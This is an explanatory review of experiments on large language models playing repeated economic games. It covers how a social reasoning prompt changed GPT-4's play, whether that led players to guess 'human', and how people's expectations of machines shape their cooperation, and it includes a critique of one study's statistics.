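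Gemini's predictions were probably worse than chance for a related reason. As the employee, it worked in only 23% of rounds, and since it always chose the best reply to its own prediction, it must have expected no inspection in the other 77%. But the employer was responding to the frequent shirking by inspecting more often. Gemini still earned less than the 25 cents a player choosing at random would get. In this game, much of the benefit of SCoT came from breaking a rigid habit, and only GPT-4.1 also gained by outguessing its opponent.

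Across the eight groups of players, those that changed their choice more often from one round to the next tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.74. With so few groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to very strong. GPT-4.1 with SCoT earned about as much as people did, but it changed its choice in 70% of rounds, compared with 46% for people. A player who watched its choices, and not only its points, might notice that it switched unusually often.

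### How deeply do the models reason?

To see what kind of reasoning could lie behind the choices, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of a player to each group's data and compared how well they predicted choices left out of the fitting. The simplest learner repeats whatever paid off and pays no attention to the opponent. A player who uses fictitious play instead estimates how often the opponent picks each option and replies to that. In the inspection game, the player's estimate p of the chance that the employer won't inspect changes after each round:

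new p = p + η(o − p)

Here o is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5 and η is 0.3, one inspection lowers p to 0.35, and the player should now work.

Influence play adds a further step, because the opponent is also learning about the player:

new p = p + η(o − p) + κ(a − q)

The value a is 1 if the player has just worked and 0 otherwise, and q is the player's guess at how often the employer expects them to work. A player who works more than the employer expects can anticipate that the employer will relax, so p rises. The weight κ controls how much this anticipation counts, and when κ is zero, influence play becomes fictitious play.

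Influence play described the human participants best. With the ordinary prompt, the simple learner fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, and no learning model described Gemini better than a fixed probability of working. With SCoT, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best, and influence play fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini best. Influence play also fitted GPT-5 without a special prompt.

The simple learner fitted ordinary DeepSeek better than the other candidates did, but still described it badly. When the researchers simulated choices from the fitted learner, it chose to work in 66% of rounds, while the real DeepSeek almost never did. A model that repeats one choice may not be learning at all. Gemini with SCoT best fitted the deepest kind of reasoning tested, yet predicted its opponent worse than chance. A good fit therefore shows that a model's choices follow a certain pattern, but doesn't show that its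 reasoning works.

People also varied more among themselves than runs of the same LLM did. Participants with a higher κ earned more, which suggests that κ reflects a real difference between people. Sohail and colleagues could not check this relationship properly for the LLMs because each model's runs were so alike. This was partly because all models except GPT-5 ran with the randomness of their answers set to zero.

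### When predicting is not enough

SCoT helped less in the second game, rock-paper-scissors. In each of 40 rounds, players won a point, lost a point or tied. The models chose between the letters J, Q and Z instead of the usual words, because LLMs tend to favour some of those words. The opponents were programs at three levels. A level-0 program follows the frequencies of its own past moves and doesn't predict what its opponent will do. A level-1 program treats its opponent as level 0 and plays to beat it, and a level-2 program does the same against level 1. A player has to reason one level above a program to beat it consistently.

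Sohail and colleagues ran 566 games with DeepSeek, 568 with DeepSeek using the SCoT prompt, and 566 with GPT-5, each against one of three levels of opponent. They compared the models with 172 people who each faced all three levels. SCoT made no significant difference to DeepSeek's overall payoff, and people outscored both versions. However, the prompt reduced DeepSeek's decline against stronger opponents. For each step up in the opponent's level, DeepSeek's payoff fell by about 0.23 points per round without SCoT and 0.12 with it, while people's fell by 0.03. GPT-5's payoff rose by 0.06 per step, and it outscored every other group at every level.

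The fitted models also differ in this game. Without SCoT, DeepSeek matched a player who estimates the opponent's level and adapts to it. With SCoT, it matched fictitious play, which counts the opponent's past moves and takes one step of reasoning. Asking about the opponent's next move may have encouraged DeepSeek to stop at that one step. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the prompt was too vague for this game, and that more specific instructions might help less capable models.

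A separate experiment with GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. In *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026) tested a more elaborate form of prediction, in which the LLM writes several hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, such as that it copies the previous move. Each hypothesis has a score that rises when its prediction of the next move is correct and falls when it is wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its score passes a threshold, which takes four correct predictions in a row if the score starts from zero. That is about as long as GPT-4 needed to predict a turn-taking partner.

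In the Battle of the Sexes, this agent coordinated better than plain GPT-4o. In rock-paper-scissors, it could exploit an opponent that always played the same move. Against opponents that changed their moves, it often predicted correctly but didn't consistently act on its predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore added a step in which the agent compares what it earned with what its best alternative would have earned and revises its strategy. This version did best against every opponent in rock-paper-scissors.

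Predicting only one move ahead also worked poorly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One opponent cooperated first and then copied the agent's previous move, apart from a planned defection in round ten. The prediction agent defected for the immediate gain, the opponent copied it, and both got stuck defecting. In this version, defecting throughout earns 28 points, while cooperating throughout earns 54. The agent with the extra step broke the cycle by cooperating. Plain GPT-4o did better than both agents against several other opponents, including LLMs told to be cooperative or humanlike. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, averaged only five runs per setting and used no human opponents, so the failures of simple prediction are more informative than the exact rankings.

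### Models that reason before answering

GPT-5's results suggest that newer models need SCoT less. Without being told to predict anything, GPT-5 earned about as much in the inspection game as GPT-4.1 did with SCoT. In rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to all three levels of opponent, while people did so reliably only against the simplest. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the opponent's likely move before each choice. GPT-4 couldn't do this when it answered with a single letter, and much of what SCoT did was give it that chance.

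Sohail and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with SCoT because the model already reasons by default, so they cannot say whether the prompt would have added anything. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 could come from its size or training as well as from its reasoning before each move. The models received the last ten rounds as text, while the human participants had to remember them, which makes the comparison with people less even.

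GPT-5's success in the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors also doesn't show that reasoning can replace SCoT in the games that Akata and colleagues gave to human participants. Players succeed in the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors by outguessing the opponent. Neither game has a convention, like taking turns, that benefits both players, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-5 would alternate in the Battle of the Sexes. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, careful reasoning may even lead to more defection, because working backwards from a known last round favours it.

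## Does a social reasoning prompt make players take the model for a human?

In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, participants guessed "human" more often when GPT-4 used social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting than when it did not. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper graphs the two rates without giving percentages, and some of its printed statistics contradict each other. The experiment also can't show what about the prompted model caused the difference.

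### The participants and their opponents

Each participant faced the same version of GPT-4 in both games, so the study compares the two prompts across two groups of people and the two games within the same people. The researchers varied which game came first so that practice and tiredness would affect both games about equally.

The instructions told participants that they would face a different player in each game, so they had no reason to apply their first guess to the second opponent. They could not chat, so they could judge an opponent only by the moves and, possibly, by how long those moves took to arrive.

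Participants were fluent in English, had completed at least ten studies on Prolific and had a record of approved work there. Their average age was 26.7, and 89 of the 195 were women. Each point in the games added a penny to their bonus, and they earned £11.41 an hour on average.

Akata and colleagues excluded another 21 or so players who did not choose within the 20-second limit. The number of participants in the score analysis suggests that these players were not among the 195, in which case the results leave out about one in ten of those who started. The researchers don't say which version of GPT-4 the excluded players had faced. If one version caused more timeouts than the other, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable, although there is no obvious reason why it would.

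### How the prompt changed the games

The table gives the published results. β is the estimated difference between the SCoT and base groups, and it is positive when the value is higher with SCoT. The test statistic is β divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none.

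| Outcome | β | Test statistic | 95% interval as printed | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's average score, Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | t = 3.49 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Participant's average score, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | t = 0.47 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Both players choose the same option, Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | z = 3.59 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Both players cooperate, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 | z = 2.54 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |
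| Participant guesses "human", both games | 0.54 | z = 8.31 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 17.6 |

The graphs show average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, so the first two estimates are probably in points per round. If so, participants earned about seven more points over ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 used SCoT.

The other three outcomes are yes-or-no, so their estimates are most likely in log-odds, the usual unit for such data. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and adding β to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^β. For matching choices, e^0.33 is about 1.4. If pairs matched in 50% of rounds with the base model, they would match in about 58% with SCoT, or a little under one extra match per game. Each player gets 7 or 10 points for a match, so one extra match would account for most of the seven extra points. The higher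 scores and the more frequent matches are therefore largely the same finding.

This gain is much smaller than in the simulations, where a program that alternated between the options whatever GPT-4 did scored 30 more points when GPT-4 used SCoT. A person who noticed that base GPT-4 always chose the same option could choose it too and collect 7 points a round, so the prompt had less room to raise scores.

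More matching doesn't necessarily mean more turn-taking. GPT-4 with SCoT also gave way almost at once to a program that always chose its own favourite option, so a stubborn participant could have earned more against it without taking turns. Akata and colleagues report the share of matching rounds in the main article and analyse how play developed over time in a supplement.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperated in the same round slightly more often with SCoT. If they had done so in 50% of rounds with the base model, the estimate implies about 56% with SCoT, or roughly half a round more per game. This is compatible with participants' scores hardly changing. A round of mutual cooperation earns a participant 3 points more than a round in which both defect, but 2 points less than a round in which the participant defects and GPT-4 cooperates. Replacing half a round of either with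 mutual cooperation would change scores by far too little for this experiment to detect, since the interval for the score difference runs from about 3 points fewer per game to 5 points more.

### How many more players said "human"

The prompt multiplied the odds of a "human" guess by about 1.7 (e^0.54). Without the base model's rate, this doesn't give a percentage for either group, but it limits the gap between them. If players called base GPT-4 human 30% of the time, they would have called the SCoT version human about 42% of the time. With a base rate of 40%, the SCoT rate would be about 53%, and with 50%, about 63%. Across this range the prompt adds 12 or 13 percentage points, or about one extra "human" guess in every eight.

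We can't tell from the estimate whether most participants took the prompted model for a person. *AI Meets Game Theory*, a press release from Akata's institute, Helmholtz Munich, quotes her as saying that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI." The experiment supports this if she means that many guesses were wrong. It doesn't support the stronger claim that participants couldn't tell AIs from people, because none of them played against a person.

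### Do the statistics fit together?

The printed 95% interval for the guesses, 0.05 to 0.42, can't be right, because it doesn't contain the estimate of 0.54. It is identical to the interval for joint cooperation, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. The standard error for the guesses is 0.54/8.31, or 0.065, and going the usual 1.96 or so standard errors either side of the estimate gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.67. The same calculation reproduces the printed intervals for the other four outcomes almost exactly. This mistake alone would not weaken the finding, since the corrected interval is further from zero than the printed one.

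The standard error of 0.065 is more worrying. When two groups are of similar size and the answers are fairly evenly split, the standard error of a difference in log-odds is about 4/√N, where N is the number of independent answers. The 195 participants made two guesses each, 390 in total, so the standard error should be about 0.20. A standard error of 0.065 would require around 3,800 answers.

One possible explanation is that each guess entered the regression ten times. Records of a repeated game usually have one row per round, so 195 participants playing two games of ten rounds would produce 3,900 rows. If the guess made after each game was repeated in all ten of its rows, and the analysis treated these as independent answers, β would stay the same but its standard error would be about a third of the correct size. The table shows how this would affect the result. Its last column assumes,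 for illustration, that players called the base model human 40% of the time.

| How the guesses are counted | Answers | Standard error | z | 95% interval for β | "Human" rate with SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per round | 3,900 | 0.064 | 8.4 | 0.41 to 0.67 | 50% to 56% |
| Once per game | 390 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.14 to 0.94 | 44% to 63% |
| Once per participant | 195 | 0.29 | 1.9 | −0.02 to 1.10 | 40% to 67% |

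The top row comes close to the published z of 8.31. The second row is calculated as if a person's two guesses were independent, and the third as if the second guess always repeated the first. The correct result would lie between these two, so the prompt's effect on the guesses could be clearly significant (p ≈ 0.008) or just miss the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06).

The Bayes factor is another reason to doubt the z of 8.31. Akata and colleagues describe a standard Bayesian t-test, and with about 98 people in each group, a test statistic that large would produce a Bayes factor in the billions. They report 17.6, which corresponds to a test statistic of roughly 3 and a p-value of a few thousandths. If the Bayes factor is correct, the evidence that SCoT led more players to say "human" is good, but much weaker than the z suggests.

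This doesn't prove that the analysis repeated the guesses; the z or the β could be a misprint, for example. The data and code are public on GitHub, so anyone can settle the question by rerunning the regression with one row per guess and accounting for each person having guessed twice. A simpler check would use only each participant's first guess, which no earlier opponent could have influenced.

A milder version of the problem may affect the results for matching and joint cooperation. Both come from 195 games of ten rounds, or 1,950 rounds, and their standard errors are about the size expected if every round were independent. But rounds within a game depend on each other. Base GPT-4 stops cooperating for good after a single defection, so a participant who defects in round two can rule out joint cooperation for the rest of the game. The score results seem safer, because their test statistics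 have the 193 degrees of freedom expected from comparing two groups with 195 people in total.

### Why players might have said "human"

Even if the prompt caused the difference between the groups, it changed several things at once, and players could have been responding to any of them.

Players may have recognised turn-taking as something people do, which is the explanation closest to the purpose of SCoT. An opponent who gives up their favourite option every other round seems to have a sense of fairness, or at least to have noticed the other player. In the simulations, however, GPT-4 with SCoT only started to alternate halfway through the game, so a participant would have seen a few turns at most. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has no equivalent, because taking turns to defect earns each player an average of 5 points a round, no more than if both always defect.

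Players may instead have reacted to how rigid the base model was. Someone who sees the same letter ten times in a row may suspect a program without thinking about fairness. If so, an opponent that switched letters at random would also seem more human than base GPT-4, even though it would be a worse partner. This explanation could apply to both games, because base GPT-4 also repeats the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma once a participant has defected.

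Participants may also have guessed "human" because they scored well. Someone who earned more points may have felt that the other player was cooperative, and may have found that easier to believe of a person. If so, the pattern of moves affected guesses only through the score. The prompt should then have had little effect on guesses after the Prisoner's Dilemma, where scores barely differed, and participants with higher scores should have guessed "human" more often within each group.

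The last possibility is a difference in response time. SCoT asks GPT-4 two questions per round instead of one, which probably takes longer. If participants could see the delay, they may have taken it for a person thinking. Akata and colleagues do not mention whether they equalised the delays. A program can easily hide them, for instance by requesting GPT-4's move while the participant is still deciding. If theirs did not, the prompt could have made GPT-4 seem more human even in games where it made the same moves as the base model.

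The published estimate combines both games, so analysing the guesses separately for each game would help to narrow down the explanation. An effect found only after the Battle of the Sexes would suggest turn-taking or better scores, while an effect of the same size after both games would fit rigidity or timing better. But with about 195 guesses per game, the comparison could detect only large differences.

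If the prompt worked only by adding matching rounds, slightly less than one extra match per game would have to raise the log-odds of a "human" guess by 0.54, so each extra match would roughly double the odds. That is a large effect for one round, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma each extra round of joint cooperation would need an even larger one. The prompt may have completely changed some games and left most others as they were, a pattern the averages would hide. Otherwise, players must have been reacting to something besides the number of matching or cooperative rounds, such as the order or timing of the moves.

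### What a mediation analysis would add

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Here the prompt would be the cause, the guess would be the outcome, and the number of matching rounds could be the intermediate step, or mediator. The analysis uses two equations:

matches = a₀ + a × prompt

chance of "human" = b₀ + c′ × prompt + b × matches

The variable "prompt" is 1 for SCoT and 0 for the base model. The number a is how many matches the prompt adds, and b is how much each match changes the chance of a "human" guess among players with the same version of GPT-4. The product a × b is the prompt's effect through matching, and c′ is the rest of its effect.

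Suppose the prompt adds 0.8 matches per game and each match raises the chance of a "human" guess by 5 percentage points. Only the 0.8 comes from the experiment, and it assumes that pairs matched in about half of the rounds with the base model. Matching would then explain 4 points of the prompt's effect. If the whole effect were 13 points, something else would have to explain the other 9. Researchers could repeat the calculation with the participant's score, the number of times GPT-4 switched letters, or its response time if the program recorded it.

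The weak point is b, the link between matching and players' guesses, because the researchers randomised the prompt but not the number of matches, which depends on the participant as well as on GPT-4. Trusting people may be more willing to compromise in the game and also more inclined to think that a stranger is human, which would make b positive even if matching had no influence on anyone's guess. The guess could also influence matching, since someone who decides in round three that the opponent is a person may start to cooperate as a result. Participants gave their answer only at the end, so the data can't show when they made up their minds.

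A new experiment could avoid both problems by using simple programs as opponents. One could alternate, another could switch letters at random and a third could repeat its favourite, each replying either instantly or after a few seconds. If people found the alternating program more human than the random one at the same speed, this would be evidence that turn-taking makes an opponent seem human. If the delay alone made people more likely to take all three programs for humans, the result with GPT-4 might be due more to its response time than to its social reasoning. To test whether a good score matters by itself, the researchers could vary the points for a match without changing how the opponent plays.

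### How far the result extends

Akata and colleagues tested only GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A model that reasons before every move might play less rigidly without SCoT, which would leave less for the prompt to change. Newer models also differ widely in how readily they cooperate, even those from the same developer, so there is no reason to expect players to find them all equally human.

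The choice of games also limits the result. The researchers suggest testing games with an unknown end, games with more than two players and games in which players choose an amount instead of one of two options. Continued cooperation makes more sense for a selfish player when the end is unknown, so it might be weaker evidence of whether the opponent is a person. A wordless game in which players choose F or J also tests only a small part of what people normally use to recognise each other. Helmholtz Munich goes well beyond the findings when it links them to AI that could encourage patients to take their medication or support people with anxiety, because those tasks depend on conversation and the experiment had none.

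The participants were mostly in their twenties and had all taken part in online studies before. Some may have played against computer opponents in those studies, which could have made them quicker to suspect a program, or better at spotting one, than the general public. Both groups came from this pool, so the comparison between prompts is still fair. The prompt might have a different effect on older people, or on regular players of a particular game who know how its human players behave.

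The sample was also small for the question. Akata and colleagues chose a number of participants similar to those in earlier publications, without calculating in advance how many they needed. If the true effect is the 0.54 they estimated, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference about three times out of four, assuming that each person's two guesses are independent. If the second guess always repeated the first, it would find one only about half the time. A failed replication of the same size would therefore be only weak evidence against the effect, and one with about 800 participants would be more informative.

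As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication, a critique of the statistics for the guesses, or a version of the experiment with a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest follow-up is by Sohail and colleagues, who gave SCoT to several newer models, but the opponents were computer programs, so no human player had to judge whether they were facing a person or a model. A useful repeat with a model that reasons by default would test the ordinary prompt as well as SCoT and have some participants play against each other.

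## What do people expect of a machine opponent, and how does that shape their guess?

Someone who has seen only an opponent's moves can compare them with what they expect of a person and of a machine, and judge from that which one made them. Either expectation can be wrong, and expectations of machines can also go out of date.

### Weighing two expectations

Probability theory gives a rule for this comparison:

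odds of a human after the game = odds of a human before the game × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(moves | human) / P(moves | machine)

P(moves | human) is the probability that a human would make these moves, and P(moves | machine) is the probability that a machine would. A player who considers a human and a machine opponent equally likely before seeing any moves starts with odds of 1. The moves make a human opponent more likely when the ratio P(moves | human) / P(moves | machine) is above 1, and less likely when it is below 1.

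The figures in this example are invented. A player has finished ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and has some idea of how people and machines play it.

| Opponent's moves | Share of people expected to play this way | Share of machines expected to play this way | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a human, if half of opponents are human | Chance of a human, if nine in ten are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
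| Takes turns | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% | 96% |
| Always picks its favourite | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% | 78% |

The player expects only 30% of people to take turns but even fewer machines to do so, so taking turns is evidence of a human here. Moves that people and machines make equally often have a ratio of 1 and should not change the player's mind, however friendly or clever they seem. In the last column, even a stubborn opponent is probably human, because machines are rare.

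On the bell-curve model, the logarithm of this ratio is d′ times the distance of the impression of humanness from the midpoint between the peaks. A player's threshold, c, therefore corresponds to a ratio of e^(d′ × c). For the humanlike AI in the picture-description game, d′ was 0.8 and c was −0.6, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. Participants were willing to say "human" even when the evidence slightly favoured an AI, which makes sense for a player who expects about 60% of partners to be human.

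Players don't do this arithmetic in their heads, but a quick impression can roughly approximate it. The rule can't correct wrong expectations, though. If most machines actually take turns, the player in the example will repeatedly mistake them for people and may do worse than chance.

### Do people expect machines to be clever or cooperative?

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested what people expect of a machine by having 72 students play a number-guessing game against opponents they knew to be machines. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Tied players share the prize.

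A good choice depends on how far the others think ahead. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of about 50 and picks about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way picks about 22, and continuing the argument leads to zero, the equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching alone. Most people choose numbers well above zero, and a lower choice suggests that a player expects more reasoning from the others.

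Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the LLMs. Half of the students chose a lower number against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, while 38% chose a higher one, by 7 points on average. Three students (4.2%) chose zero against people, and eleven (15.3%) chose zero against the LLMs.

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices against the LLMs. Of the eleven who chose zero, six expected the LLMs to reason their way to zero, and another four expected them to cooperate, so that everyone would choose zero and share the prize.

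Both expectations were wrong, since both LLMs, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50. The mistake didn't make the students lose, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. They also learned the LLMs' choices only at the end, so nothing during the game would have shown them that the LLMs reasoned less than they expected.

The evidence for a general shift in play is modest. Every student faced the human opponents first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the LLMs because they had already practiced. When the researchers left out the one session in which the human version was the first task, the average difference shrank from 6 points to about 4 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). The increase in zeros was similar in size but also not significant (p = 0.07). The participants were also mostly students of quantitative subjects, who may expect more reasoning from a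 machine than other people would.

### Playing against an AI that talks

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, people can play very differently depending on whether they expect a clever opponent or a cooperative one. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played the game for money, most of them against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Players were told whether their partner was an AI or a person.

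Each participant played seven games, each with a new partner. After every round, a game had an 80% chance of continuing, so players couldn't work backwards from a known last round. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Some participants never chatted with GPT-5.2, some chatted with it before the first round of each game, and some chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

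The researchers then estimated the mix of strategies behind each group's choices. They worked out what each candidate strategy would do after every history of play, allowed for occasional mistakes, and chose the mix that made the observed choices most probable. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, and always defects after that.

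| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant's cooperation rate | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

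Two other strategies account for the rest of each row. One conversation raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 from about half of all rounds to more than four-fifths. People who chatted before every round also cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with a human. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. Their table supports this only for the groups that chatted before every round, since grim trigger was the most common strategy against GPT-5.2 after a single chat. Even with chat before every round, an estimated 54% of participants used strategies that respond to a defection, while 40% cooperated unconditionally.

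The 40% estimate for unconditional cooperation is uncertain because, as long as nobody defects, a player who always cooperates makes the same moves as one using tit-for-tat or grim trigger. With GPT-5.2 and constant chat, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, so there was little evidence to tell these players apart. Many of the "unconditional" cooperators may never have had a reason to punish. The rise in unconditional cooperation from 15% to 40% just misses significance (p = 0.06), but the evidence that tit-for-tat disappeared is stronger (p = 0.001).

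The groups also came from different universities. The researchers ran the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, because they had run out of participants in Lancaster. They consider the two student populations comparable, but any difference between the groups could be partly due to the university.

Participants without chat often took advantage of GPT-5.2. Cooperation broke down in 64% of their games, and the participant defected first in nearly all of these. They may have expected the AI to defect, or they may have expected it to cooperate and felt free to exploit it. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They cite an earlier study by Karpus and colleagues (2021), in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, yet cooperated less with it and felt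 less guilty about exploiting it. The way people treat a machine therefore may not show what they expect it to do.

### Fair, selfish and cooperative machines

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which psychologists call the machine penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether it applies to LLMs that can talk. They recruited 1,152 students at Chinese universities to play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. The two players each sent two messages before choosing.

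Some students played against each other and others against GPT-4 with one of three persona prompts. GPT-4 was instructed to consider its partner's payoff as well as its own in the cooperative version, only its own in the selfish version, and both, but its own first, in the fair version. Half of the students knew whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that partners could be either.

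The table shows how much less students cooperated with each version than other students did with human partners. The figures come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024). The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Version of GPT-4 | Shortfall when students knew the partner's nature | Shortfall when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
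| Fair | 4 points (−5 to 13) | 2 points (−8 to 12) |
| Cooperative | 17 points (8 to 26) | 6 points (−3 to 16) |
| Selfish | 27 points (17 to 36) | 13 points (3 to 22) |

The selfish version usually defected, so a large shortfall in cooperation with it is unsurprising. The cooperative version almost always cooperated, but students who knew it was a machine still cooperated with it much less than with people. Only the fair version drew nearly as much cooperation as human partners did. Wang and colleagues conclude that it overcame the machine penalty, but the interval is consistent with a penalty of up to 13 points.

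This study also held its sessions with the labelled fair version in Xi'an, but those with the labelled human partners and the other two versions in Kunming. Part of the fair version's advantage over the cooperative one could therefore come from differences between the students. The unlabelled comparison between the fair version and human partners is easier to interpret because both groups were in Xi'an, and it also shows little difference.

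After the game, students estimated how often the other participants had cooperated, with a bonus for a correct answer. Those who had played the fair version of the machine gave higher estimates than those who had played people, but didn't cooperate more themselves. And they more often broke their promises to cooperate than students with human partners did.

### Why the two studies disagree

Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty against a cooperative AI, while Wang and colleagues found a large one. The results probably differ mainly because a selfish player has different incentives in the two games.

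In the Chinese experiment, a student who defected against a cooperating partner earned 80 points instead of 70 and never met that partner again. Students could therefore exploit the cooperative version of GPT-4 without retaliation, and those who cooperated with it did so out of goodwill or to keep a promise.

In the British experiment, players kept the same partner, who could punish them for defecting. Defecting against a cooperating partner gained a player 7 points, but each later round of mutual defection earned them 13 points less than mutual cooperation. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so a player could expect four more rounds and a loss of 52 points if the partner kept punishing. GPT-5.2 did punish, and in the games without chat it often kept defecting until the end. A player who cared only about money had good reason to cooperate with it.

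GPT-5.2 thus cooperated first and retaliated, while the cooperative version of GPT-4 kept cooperating whatever the other player did. The two studies also used different student populations. Their results are compatible if people exploit a machine when they lose nothing by it and cooperate with one that can retaliate. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither varied the length of the relationship.

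### Earlier experiments with hidden or false identities

Researchers studied hidden identity in repeated games before LLMs could play them. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested a learning program called S#. It chose from a set of strategies and looked for another when its current one earned less than a target score. It could also send messages before each round, but only from a fixed list, such as proposals and threats that matched its strategy.

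In Crandall and colleagues' final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, against each other or against S#, through a screen that hid the partner's identity. Neither kind of pair cooperated often without messages, but the share of rounds in which both players cooperated doubled for both kinds when they could send them. Crandall and colleagues report that many participants couldn't distinguish S# from a human. The fixed list of messages removed spelling and style as clues, although S# used the messages in a different pattern from people. A later article, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often failed to establish cooperation with people when it couldn't talk to them.

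In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, either against another person or against S++, the program that S# builds on. They gave about half of each group a true description of their partner and the rest a false one.

This design separates the effect of what the partner did from the effect of what the player believed about it. People who played S++ cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for people who played a human. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. When the researchers disclosed that S++ was a bot, cooperation with it was about ten percentage points lower, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners.

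The label made no significant difference in the first round, before the players had seen each other play. In the second round, after controlling for the partner's first move, a player's odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high if they believed the partner was human.

The gap then lasted for the whole game, even after fifty rounds with S++. Another 190 people who knew they were playing a bot were also told that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. They behaved almost exactly like those who did not get this advice.

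A player's belief about their partner can also change how the partner behaves. When people cooperated less with S++, it earned less and lowered its target score, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Players who start to defect because they suspect a program may therefore get a less cooperative partner and take its behaviour as confirmation of their suspicion.

### The same moves can mean different things

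A social reasoning prompt can make a model seem more human without changing its language. The model's moves may come closer to what players expect of people, or further from what they expect of machines. Either change raises the likelihood ratio in favor of a human opponent. In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 may have seemed more human just because it seemed less rigid than players expected a machine to be.

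Someone who expects a machine to reason perfectly would expect it to defect throughout a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and would take cooperation as a sign of a human. Someone who expects machines to be helpful would expect cooperation, and would take defection as a sign of a human. The students who chose zero against ChatGPT and Claude included both kinds of player, so an average may combine guesses from people who interpret the same moves in opposite ways.

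Players who take cooperation as a sign of a human can misjudge GPT-5.2. In the games without chat, it cooperated in the first round 98% to 100% of the time, while participants did so 58% of the time. If people play the first round the same way against each other, a person is about 0.6 times as likely as GPT-5.2 to cooperate in it and at least 21 times as likely to defect. If half of all opponents are human and the rest are GPT-5.2, an opponent who cooperates in the first round has a 37% chance of being human, and one who defects has at least a 95% chance. These figures are rough because the participants knew they were playing an AI and may behave differently with people.

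Kindness can also seem artificial to players who chat. In a study by Wang and colleagues, students who didn't know whether their partners were human guessed afterwards. Those who had played people leaned towards "human", and those who had played any version of GPT-4 leaned towards "not human". Students who had played the cooperative version rated it 2.5 for cooperativeness on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who had played people rated their partners −0.9. GPT-4 could seem more cooperative than a person and still not seem human, although students may have recognised it from its messages, whatever moves it made.

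If more people come to see AIs as reliably cooperative, a prompt that makes a model take turns could stop helping it pass as human, and a stubborn opponent might seem more human than a considerate one. In the invented example, taking turns had a ratio of 3 because the player expected it of only 10% of machines. If the player came to expect it of 60%, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and the chance that the opponent was human would fall from 75% to 33%, even if the opponent made the same moves.

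This is a prediction, since none of these experiments asked the same question in different years. Researchers could test it by having participants estimate, before the game, how often people and AIs would make certain moves. If a player's estimates predict their guess better than the moves alone do, the guess depends on expectations. Repeating the experiment every few years would then show whether those expectations are changing.

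## What changes when the opponent can talk and is told to sound human?

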